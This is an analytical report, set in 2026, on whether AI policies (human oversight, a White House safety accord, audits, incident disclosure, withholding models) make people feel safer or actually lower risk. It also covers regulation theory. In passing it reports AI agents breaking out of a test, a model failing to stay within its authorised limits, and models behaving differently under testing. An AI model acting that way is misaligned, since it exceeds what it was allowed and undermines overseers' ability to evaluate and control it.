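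This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, so they can't call every message persuasive. But it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message is ineffective. Suppose that 2% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 10% after reading one about extinction and 12% after reading one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message, even though it made people five times as likely to sign. The experiment also recorded only what people said would persuade them, not what they did.

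*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, describes a British randomised trial run by the research organisation Social Change Lab in March 2026. The 3,467 participants each read about one type of harm from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

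The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably rates the harms relative to one another, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. Extinction came last in both studies. Jobs ranked first in the American study but did only moderately well in the British one, where environmental harm ranked first. The American study had no environmental theme.

According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If so, a campaign could frighten people more without making them more likely to act. But angry people may have been more willing to sign before they read anything, so this finding is weaker than the comparison between harms.

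The same post points out that PauseAI, a group campaigning against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, while a petition against one data centre in a Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco was also small, drawing between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But the protests and the petition are hard to compare fairly, because signing a petition takes a minute and residents can reasonably expect to stop a single building.

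Evidence that extinction messages have become less effective over time is even weaker. According to the LessWrong post, the Seismic Foundation's survey in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Seismic survey as part of the evidence that such concern held steady at around 60%. These findings conflict unless the surveys measured different things, which they may have.

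Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that worry about losing control of AI became a national topic in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and alarming estimates from other insiders. About a third of Americans gave pollsters a strong answer on the risk to humanity. thezvi's newsletter post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who said that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Even after that rise, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues he tracks.

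These polls show that many people can take the danger seriously and that attention can rise quickly, but not that talk of extinction caused the rise. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that anger about data centres had been building for months and then merged with fear of misaligned AI agents. If she is right, the everyday complaint and the fear of catastrophe reinforced each other.

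An argument by Trippenbach and colleagues may explain the change. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions remembered other bombed cities, so the danger was not abstract. By the same reasoning, a real attack by AI agents could make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine, which is what Engagious found.

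A real event may not be necessary, though. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment that compared several stories about AI risk. The most compelling was an invented story about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The others came from news reports.

The claim that extinction is a weak opening message has fairly good support from two countries and two methods, but the stronger claim that it can't mobilise people does not. Both experiments took place before the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody seems to have repeated them since. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without much reducing people's concern about present harms. They also asked participants about signing a petition, which would bear directly on the dispute, but the main article doesn't report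 the results.

### Messages that make AI more welcome

Reassuring messages also work, at least on what people say they support. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, tested arguments for AI in a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. A promise of practical improvements in the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times, persuaded people more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Messages in both directions seem to work better when people can picture the result.

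*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people became more supportive of AI after being told that scientists agreed. Abel Brodeur's team at the University of Ottawa tested messages about AI and energy use. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. Messages from scientists and journalists had similar effects.

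None of these messages changes any AI system. A government could use them to raise support for a safe product or a dangerous one, and people's answers would look the same.

### What people want from a rule

Supporting a rule, trusting an AI system and feeling safe are different attitudes, though researchers often treat them as one. A person may support compulsory testing because she distrusts AI, trust a navigation app without caring how the government regulates it, and still feel uneasy about how AI will develop.

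In the largest recent experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

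This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of winning. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and so neither aim could win. All of the gap must come from the remaining 57%:

12 / 0.57 = 21 points

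When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety by roughly 60% to 40%. The preferences for governments over firms, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large.

There were exceptions. In China, the preference for safety could have been due to chance, and people preferred national rules to international ones. Americans didn't clearly prefer either. Brazilians slightly preferred firms to governments as rule-makers. For AI at work, people in the seven countries taken together didn't clearly prefer either governments or firms.

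People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Support for regulation in general was higher among older, better-educated and richer people, and among those who knew more about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of the proposals, but not people's views of AI, so the experiment can't show that increasing people's worry would make them want stricter rules.

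A proposal's stated purpose had by far the largest effect of the three features. Respondents read that a rule would strengthen people's safety, but not how it would do so or whether it would work. Edelman would have recognised the danger that a government could win the same support with a law that announced the right aim but changed very little.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to be trusted and to last. That is plausible, and they cite other research for it, but their experiment doesn't test it. They asked about trust in governments and technology companies as background, but didn't ask whether any of the proposals would increase that trust or whether people would feel safer under the rules they chose.

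### Certificates and labels

A certification label indicates that somebody has checked an AI system against a standard. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about these labels. People said they would trust AI more, and be more willing to use it, if it carried a label. The interviewees thought a label could address worries about privacy more easily than doubts about how well a system performed.

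Participants were responding to labels in imagined situations, and an unearned label could have produced the same trust. To learn whether certification helps people judge risk, researchers would have to show them both good and bad systems. A useful label would raise trust in the good systems and leave people wary of the bad ones. If it raised trust in both, it would be security theatre, making people feel safer without helping them judge risk.

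Labels on AI-made content are meant to tell people where it came from. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made readers think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help, so a newspaper that used the label when AI had only tidied its prose could lose readers' trust for no good reason.

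Warning labels on some items can also make people trust unlabelled false items more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper of that name. They showed 5,271 people online a mix of true and false news headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than a control group did. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing.

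This reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose that 20 of every 100 images on a website are AI-made, and that the site labels half of them. Ten of the 90 unlabelled images are then AI-made, or 11%, so a visitor is right to trust an unlabelled image somewhat more than before. But if she thinks the site catches nine in ten, she will expect only two AI-made images among 82 unlabelled ones, or about 2%. She might have guessed the true figure of 20% if there were no labels, but now she has a false sense of security, because she underestimates the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made by a factor of more than four.

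In Pennycook's second experiment, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified by a fact-checker. People could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. A website could likewise mark images whose origin it had confirmed. The comparison with false news is imperfect, though, because an AI-made picture may be harmless and a real photograph can mislead.

### Measuring reassurance and risk together

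None of these experiments on AI measured both how much a policy reassures people and how much it reduces risk. They recorded participants' beliefs, support, trust or willingness to act, and did not change the dangers themselves. The evaluation of reassurance policing in England did measure both reassurance and risk, by asking people about their fear and about the crimes they had suffered.

One reason may be cost. Suppose a bank wants to know whether holding large transfers for a day reduces voice-cloning fraud and makes customers feel safer. It applies the hold to some customers, chosen at random, and not to others. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in a proportion from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

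n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the hold raised the share of customers who feel safe from 50% to 55%, a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the change. If it halved the share who lose money in a year, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the bank would need about 47,000 people in each group to detect that. A survey company can recruit the smaller sample in a few days, but only a bank, a regulator or a large technology company could easily manage the larger one.

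No sample would be large enough to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers could still show people a safeguard, record how much safer it makes them feel, and have testers measure how often it stops dangerous requests. Doing this with a weak safeguard and a strong one would show whether people can tell the difference.

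## AI policies judged by reassurance and by risk

Few studies measure both reassurance and risk, so judging an AI policy on both usually requires combining evidence from different fields. Four policies were prominent in 2026: human oversight of AI decisions, the voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House, independent audits of AI developers, and developers' decisions to disclose incidents or hold back a model.

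### Human oversight

Most Americans want a person to have the final say when doctors and hospitals use AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports answers about eight tasks from Pew's June survey. For translating for a patient, 52% would accept AI if a person did the final review, 26% would let it work alone, and 12% wanted it to have no part. People were warier when more was at stake. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to have no part, and 5% would let it decide alone.

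These answers show what people prefer, but not whether human review makes them feel safe. Another result suggests that human review may not be enough to reassure them. When Pew asked people about their own doctor using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 30% said they would be comfortable, even though a doctor would be involved. Some of the 60% may have imagined a doctor who simply passes on the software's suggestions. About half of the respondents also thought AI would make patients' health information less secure, a risk that a doctor's final check doesn't reduce.

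Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

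Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight of them work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests they often can't. An oversight rule then gives officials a false sense of security about adopting faulty software. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

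Checking an AI's suggestions can be hard even for specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists may have taken less care than usual because they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, but the drop is very large.

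Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, which are what most oversight rules are about. Combinations tended to do well when the person alone was better than the AI alone.

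Arithmetic helps to explain why a reviewer can catch errors and still not improve the result. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers, but mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. Then

share of errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an AI's error rate is e, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share f of its correct answers, review reduces errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer corrects half of those, removing five errors. If she also overturns five of the 90 correct answers, or 5.6%, she adds five new errors and the total doesn't change. When the AI is wrong in only 10 cases out of 1,000, a reviewer who corrects half the errors breaks even by overturning five of the 990 correct answers, or 0.5%. So the more accurate the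 AI is, the better the reviewer has to be at telling its mistakes from its correct answers. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan, review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors.

Supporters of oversight can reply that the human's role can be designed and tested like any other part of the system. Green similarly wants agencies to present evidence that their proposed oversight works, and then win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

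Breast screening offers an example of such a test. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each scan for risk and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, but later follow-up also found that women screened with AI had no more cancers appear between screenings than women given standard screening.

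The trial showed that a particular division of work between radiologists and AI was at least as safe as the old method. It can't show how much the radiologists added, because it had no group in which the software worked alone. An employer who tells a manager to "review" 300 computer-ranked job applications in an afternoon has no comparable evidence that the arrangement is safe, though both arrangements count as human oversight.

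### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of the same day told the government to use it wherever the law allows. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four things:

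- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks whether they work.
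- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

The companies also promised to meet to agree on standards. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or settle on one testing method. The four promises also don't include a risk level at which a company must hold a model back.

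*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so nobody can go to court simply because a company has ignored it. Trump called it morally binding when a reporter asked about its legal force. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it might try the same with a safety promise, but it would have a hard time proving that a company's controls were not "robust".

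One stated purpose of the accord was to give companies, customers and the public more confidence that advanced AI is safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote the next day that the measures should do so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*, a Taiwanese news report, describes how Trump, asked why people shouldn't worry about AI, answered that the industry has people who love the country and the world. It also reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, objected that giving AI a new name doesn't reduce its dangers, and that the administration was leaving companies to regulate themselves. If Warner is right, the accord is close to what Edelman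 called symbolic reassurance.

Polls provide little sign that the accord worked. Several published just after it can't show its effect, because people had answered the questions before it. For example, Quinnipiac published its results on AI on 30 September, but conducted the interviews from 24 to 27 September, according to 최's Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

| Question | Poll | When people answered | Favourable | Unfavourable |
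|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's handling of AI | Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 25% | 58% |
| | AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Not reported | 67% |
| | Reuters/Ipsos | November | 26% | 56% |
| Trust in leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 24% | 74% |
| Confidence in tech leaders | Pew | November | 33% | Not reported |

The AP-NORC figure comes from Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Reuters/Ipsos figures cover only registered voters and come from EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

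The September and November figures on Trump's handling of AI are similar, but they come from different pollsters, so they are weak evidence that opinion hardly changed. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC interviewed people on almost the same days, and their disapproval figures differed by nine points. An effect of the accord would have to be larger than that to stand out in this comparison.

Trump's general popularity also makes his rating on AI harder to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Trump's Approval Rating Drops* (2026) put his overall approval at 34% in July and 30% in early October. People who dislike a president tend to rate him poorly on every issue, so the accord could have slightly improved his rating on AI while his wider unpopularity cancelled out the gain, or it could equally have had no effect. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster* reported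 that his net rating on AI had fallen from about -25 in March to -34 in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, which suggests longer-running causes.

The figures on trust can mislead in the other direction. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, while Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) asked about tech leaders in general. A newspaper that reported a rise in trust from 24% to 33% after the accord would be comparing answers about different groups. Pew found less confidence in tech leaders than in any other group it asked about.

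Distrust of these executives predates the accord. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and several other company heads to expand the use of AI responsibly. Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He didn't expect a publicity campaign to change it, but thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

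The accord doesn't seem to have ended the demand for regulation either. Before the signing, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the signing, between 6 and 9 November, 52% wanted Democrats to focus on regulating AI when they took over Congress and 19% did not, according to Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump*. The two questions are too different to show a trend, but if the public had felt the problem was under control, it would probably have answered differently in November.

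The accord lowers risk only if companies do something they would not have done without it. The eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing to meet them. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

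Those scores are based on public information, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, so some may have done more than their scores reflect. But outsiders couldn't confirm it, and the same problem will arise with the accord unless the companies publish what their auditors find. The accord's most useful part may be the board committee, because directors who receive a bad report from an auditor can't claim afterwards that they didn't know about the problem, which gives them a personal reason to act.

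### Independent audits and embedded evaluators

Amodei had already promised more than the accord requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, he committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In Illinois, SB 315 takes the legislative route to independent audits. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty still binds a company when it becomes inconvenient. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release.

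An auditor is well placed to check a company's claims about what it did. She can find out whether it ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them before or after the release, and whether the published results match the logs. She can list the employees who have access to a model's weights, then try to copy some of the weights and see whether anyone notices. With enough access, she can also run her own tests. An evaluator who works inside the company sees more, including models that only staff use and faults that staff fix before any formal inspection, but she may find it harder to stay independent of her colleagues.

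She is in a much weaker position to say that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 tasks that might tempt it to break into other computers, and it never does. The highest true rate p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If customers run the model a million times a day on similar tasks, up to 1,000 break-ins a day would be compatible with the clean result. An auditor could lower that limit by running more tests, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and some models can tell the difference.

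Under the accord, auditors address the narrower question of whether a company's controls are operating as intended. Since the company decides what its controls are meant to do, weak controls that work as designed would pass.

Khlaaf and West (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have taken terms from safety engineering, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", and stripped them of their meaning. Engineers traditionally judge whether a system is safe against a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and political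 institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. Governments have set no such limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers therefore in effect set their own, and that their safety claims provide only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf and West are writing about military AI, but their point about limits applies to audits generally. Without a limit, an AI auditor can say only that a company followed its procedures, while a nuclear inspector can say that a plant has exceeded the permitted level of risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so much that a model might pass or fail depending on whom the auditor asked. Limits on something measurable, such as how often a model's safeguards let a dangerous request through, would be more practical. Khlaaf and West could reply that nobody should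 use a system where a failure would kill people unless someone can show that its risk is acceptably low.

Others object that risk management can multiply procedures without reducing harm. The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by becoming good at producing evidence for auditors. AI harms may also depend on things that no audit of the developer would cover. The maker of a voice program could test it, block requests to imitate real people, and pass every audit, but fraudsters could switch to another program, and a pensioner would still lose her savings if her bank released the money at once. A rule delaying large transfers would protect her better than another audit of the first program.

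This criticism applies best to harms with many contributing causes, like fraud. It is weaker when the cause is inside the developer's own systems. For example, an auditor who had tested the isolation of OpenAI's agents might have found the fault before the Hugging Face break-in.

The best evidence on whether audits can reduce harm comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results. The state already required pollution audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed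 fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

Both groups of factories had auditors who were officially independent. Residents would have been mostly right to trust the new audits, but the old ones would have given them a false sense of security. Like the old system, the White House accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. The reforms might achieve less for a frontier model, though, because a smoke reading is easy to repeat and has a clear limit, whereas auditors may disagree about what to measure in a model.

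It is less clear whether audits make people feel safer. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found strong support for independent safety standards, and 91% of Americans thought it important to have guardrails for AI, but people can want guardrails without feeling safe once they exist. The evidence that certification labels raise trust addresses the question more directly, though it comes from hypothetical situations. If the public learned mainly about audits that companies had failed, an honest audit system might make people more anxious, at least for a while.

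### Disclosing incidents and holding back a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Holding a model back lowers risk by reducing exposure. Millions of customers can't misuse a model they don't have, or give it access to their email and bank accounts and have it do something they never asked for. But the hazard still exists inside the company, where staff may go on using the model and thieves may try to copy its weights. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a model can do damage without being on sale. The public also benefits only if OpenAI uses the time to fix the fault, which outsiders can't easily check, and if competitors don't supply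 its customers with a model that has the same fault.

Disclosure can help victims protect themselves, help other developers look for the same fault, and give regulators and customers a reason to press the company to improve. Some evidence comes from data breaches. American states adopted laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared the states over several years and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

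That effect is small, and the comparison with AI is loose. Someone who learns that her card number has leaked can cancel the card, but she can't do much after reading that AI agents broke out of a test. Disclosing AI incidents probably helps most by informing other developers, who need technical details that mean little to the public. If so, a full report written for engineers would do more for safety than a press release, even though far fewer people would read it.

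News of an incident or a withheld model may well alarm people. When a company withholds a model, people learn that it took care, but also that it built something it considers unsafe to sell, which many will not have known. The precaution can make them think there is something to worry about, as a police officer in a quiet street can. In Engagious's focus groups, many people were horrified to hear about Hugging Face, and 최 writes that security incidents have added to public unease about AI.

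No poll isolates the effect of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Quinnipiac finished its interviews the day before the news broke, and AP-NORC finished on the day it broke. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, but by then people had heard about a summer of break-ins and much else besides the withheld model.

Experiments on vaccine messages suggest that openness can frighten people and still earn their trust. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, tested messages about a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Messages that openly described a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague, reassuring messages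 lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated.

The result is a reason to doubt that a developer can preserve public trust for long by keeping quiet about an incident, although the experiments involved a health authority, not a technology company, and the vaccines were hypothetical. People might also give a company less credit for honesty if they think it caused the problem. Cruise lost public trust after California accused it of leaving the worst part of an accident out of its first account. Companies still have an immediate incentive to stay silent, because the public hears about incidents at open companies and not at secretive ones. A law requiring every developer to report incidents would remove most of the advantage of staying silent.

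### Comparing the four policies

The table separates evidence about feelings from evidence about risk, and rates each according to how directly it bears on AI.

| Policy | Does it make people feel safer? | Does it lower risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Weak evidence. Americans want human review, but most are uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI. | Good evidence for some tested designs, such as Swedish breast screening. Good evidence that people often fail to catch a machine's errors. |
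| White House accord | No clear effect. Ratings stayed low, but the polls before and after it asked different questions or came from different pollsters. | No direct evidence. Companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. |
| Independent audits | Weak evidence. Support for independent standards is very high, and people say labels would raise their trust. | Strong evidence from Indian factories, when companies could not choose their auditors. Little direct evidence for frontier models. |
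| Disclosing incidents | Probably alarming at first. Vaccine experiments suggest that candour can raise trust. | Modest evidence from data breach laws. Indirect for AI. |
| Withholding a release | Effect unknown, because no poll isolates it. | Plausible, since it reduces exposure, but unmeasured. |

In these cases, reassurance and risk reduction diverge when people can see one part of a policy but its effect on risk depends on another part. Patients know that a doctor approved a diagnosis, but not whether she had the time and training to notice a mistake. Newspaper readers may know that a company has an auditor without knowing who chose him or what he was allowed to examine. Changing those details can make a policy that only reassured people reduce risk as well, without changing what the public sees, as happened in Gujarat.

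Disclosure is the clearest case of a policy that can lower risk while making people feel less safe. The vaccine experiments suggest that it can make people worry more about a danger but also trust whoever told them about it more. A pollster who asks only about worry would miss the gain in trust and record the policy as a failure.

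## When the gap is a problem for governance

A regulator who knows that people fear a safe product or trust a dangerous one can base rules on the risk people perceive or on the best estimate of the actual risk. Economists and legal scholars have argued about this choice for more than 30 years, mostly in connection with pollution, food and terrorism.

### Happyville

*Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) asks readers to imagine being in charge of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. Every resident believes that a natural substance in the drinking water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would pay $1,000 a year for a treatment system to remove it.

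The Director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They say nobody could ever prove the substance harmless, but they would stake their reputations that it is. The Director has told the residents this repeatedly and skilfully, but they deeply distrust government officials, so they are still frightened and still want to pay.

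Portney, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, asked what the yearly benefits of removing the substance would be. Economists usually measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which gives 1,000 × $1,000, or $1 million. Someone who counts only the cancers prevented would say zero.

He then supposed that a factory had put the substance in the water, a good survey had produced the $1,000 figure, and somebody had sued the factory. He asked whether a reader who had answered $1 million would also support damages of $1 million a year. It is easier to let residents spend their own money on a mistake than to make someone else pay for it. Most rules on AI resemble the factory case, because developers and their customers would pay for safeguards that the wider public demands.

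Something like Happyville happened in Mexico. In *Pollution de l'eau au Mexique et risques environnementaux* (2016), Lavaine found that households spent more on bottled water after an incinerator opened, although the health risk from drinking tap water was close to zero. Income and education strongly affected how much they spent. A regulator who adds up what people would pay therefore gives more weight to the fears of richer households.

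### Following the public or the experts

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two well-meaning regulators in a town where citizens overestimate the danger of their water. The populist maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs, while the paternalist uses his own. The populist would invest in cleaning the water, and the paternalist may do so too, even though he knows it is safe, because he has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation.

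A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose each resident thinks that a year of drinking tap water does h dollars of harm, when it actually does none. Bottled water costs b dollars a year, treating the tap water costs c dollars per resident, and everyone would trust the treated water. Residents buy bottles if h is larger than b, so without treatment each of them expects to lose whichever is smaller. The populist builds the plant if

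c < min(h, b)

The paternalist ignores h because that harm is imaginary, but the bottles cost real money. He builds the plant if residents are buying bottles and

c < b

Suppose each resident believes the tap water does $1,000 of harm a year, bottled water costs $600 and treatment costs $400. Residents buy bottled water, so a treatment plant would save each of them $200 a year, and both Directors build it even though it prevents no cancer. If bottled water costs $1,200 instead, residents keep drinking the tap water and worrying. The populist counts a benefit of $1,000 per resident and builds the plant, while the paternalist counts no benefit and doesn't build it. In this example, the Directors disagree only when fear doesn't change what residents do.

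The paternalist and the populist also disagree in a town where people wrongly think the water is safe. If the water does $1,000 of harm to each resident, the paternalist pays $400 to prevent it, while the populist does nothing because nobody is asking for the water to be treated. Following public opinion can therefore make people ill when they underestimate a risk, as well as waste money when they overestimate one.

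In the general framework of *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, the right change in policy often depends on how far the public's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. To see why, suppose a worker would benefit most from using an AI tool for ten hours a week, and that her loss grows with the square of the distance from ten. She loses as much by using it for six hours out of fear as by using it for 14 out of misplaced trust, though overuse would be worse if it could kill her.

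### Counting fear as a cost

The paternalist in the water example ignores how unpleasant it is to drink water one believes is poisonous. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) instead treats well-being as depending on both actual and perceived risk. Perceived risk matters partly because fear itself makes people worse off. People also act on mistaken beliefs, and a regulator may want to correct the results, for example by taxing unhealthy food.

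Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, had earlier set out the moral assumption behind this approach. Policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling them. One can then write the benefit to each Happyville resident as

benefit = actual harm avoided + spending on precautions saved + fear removed

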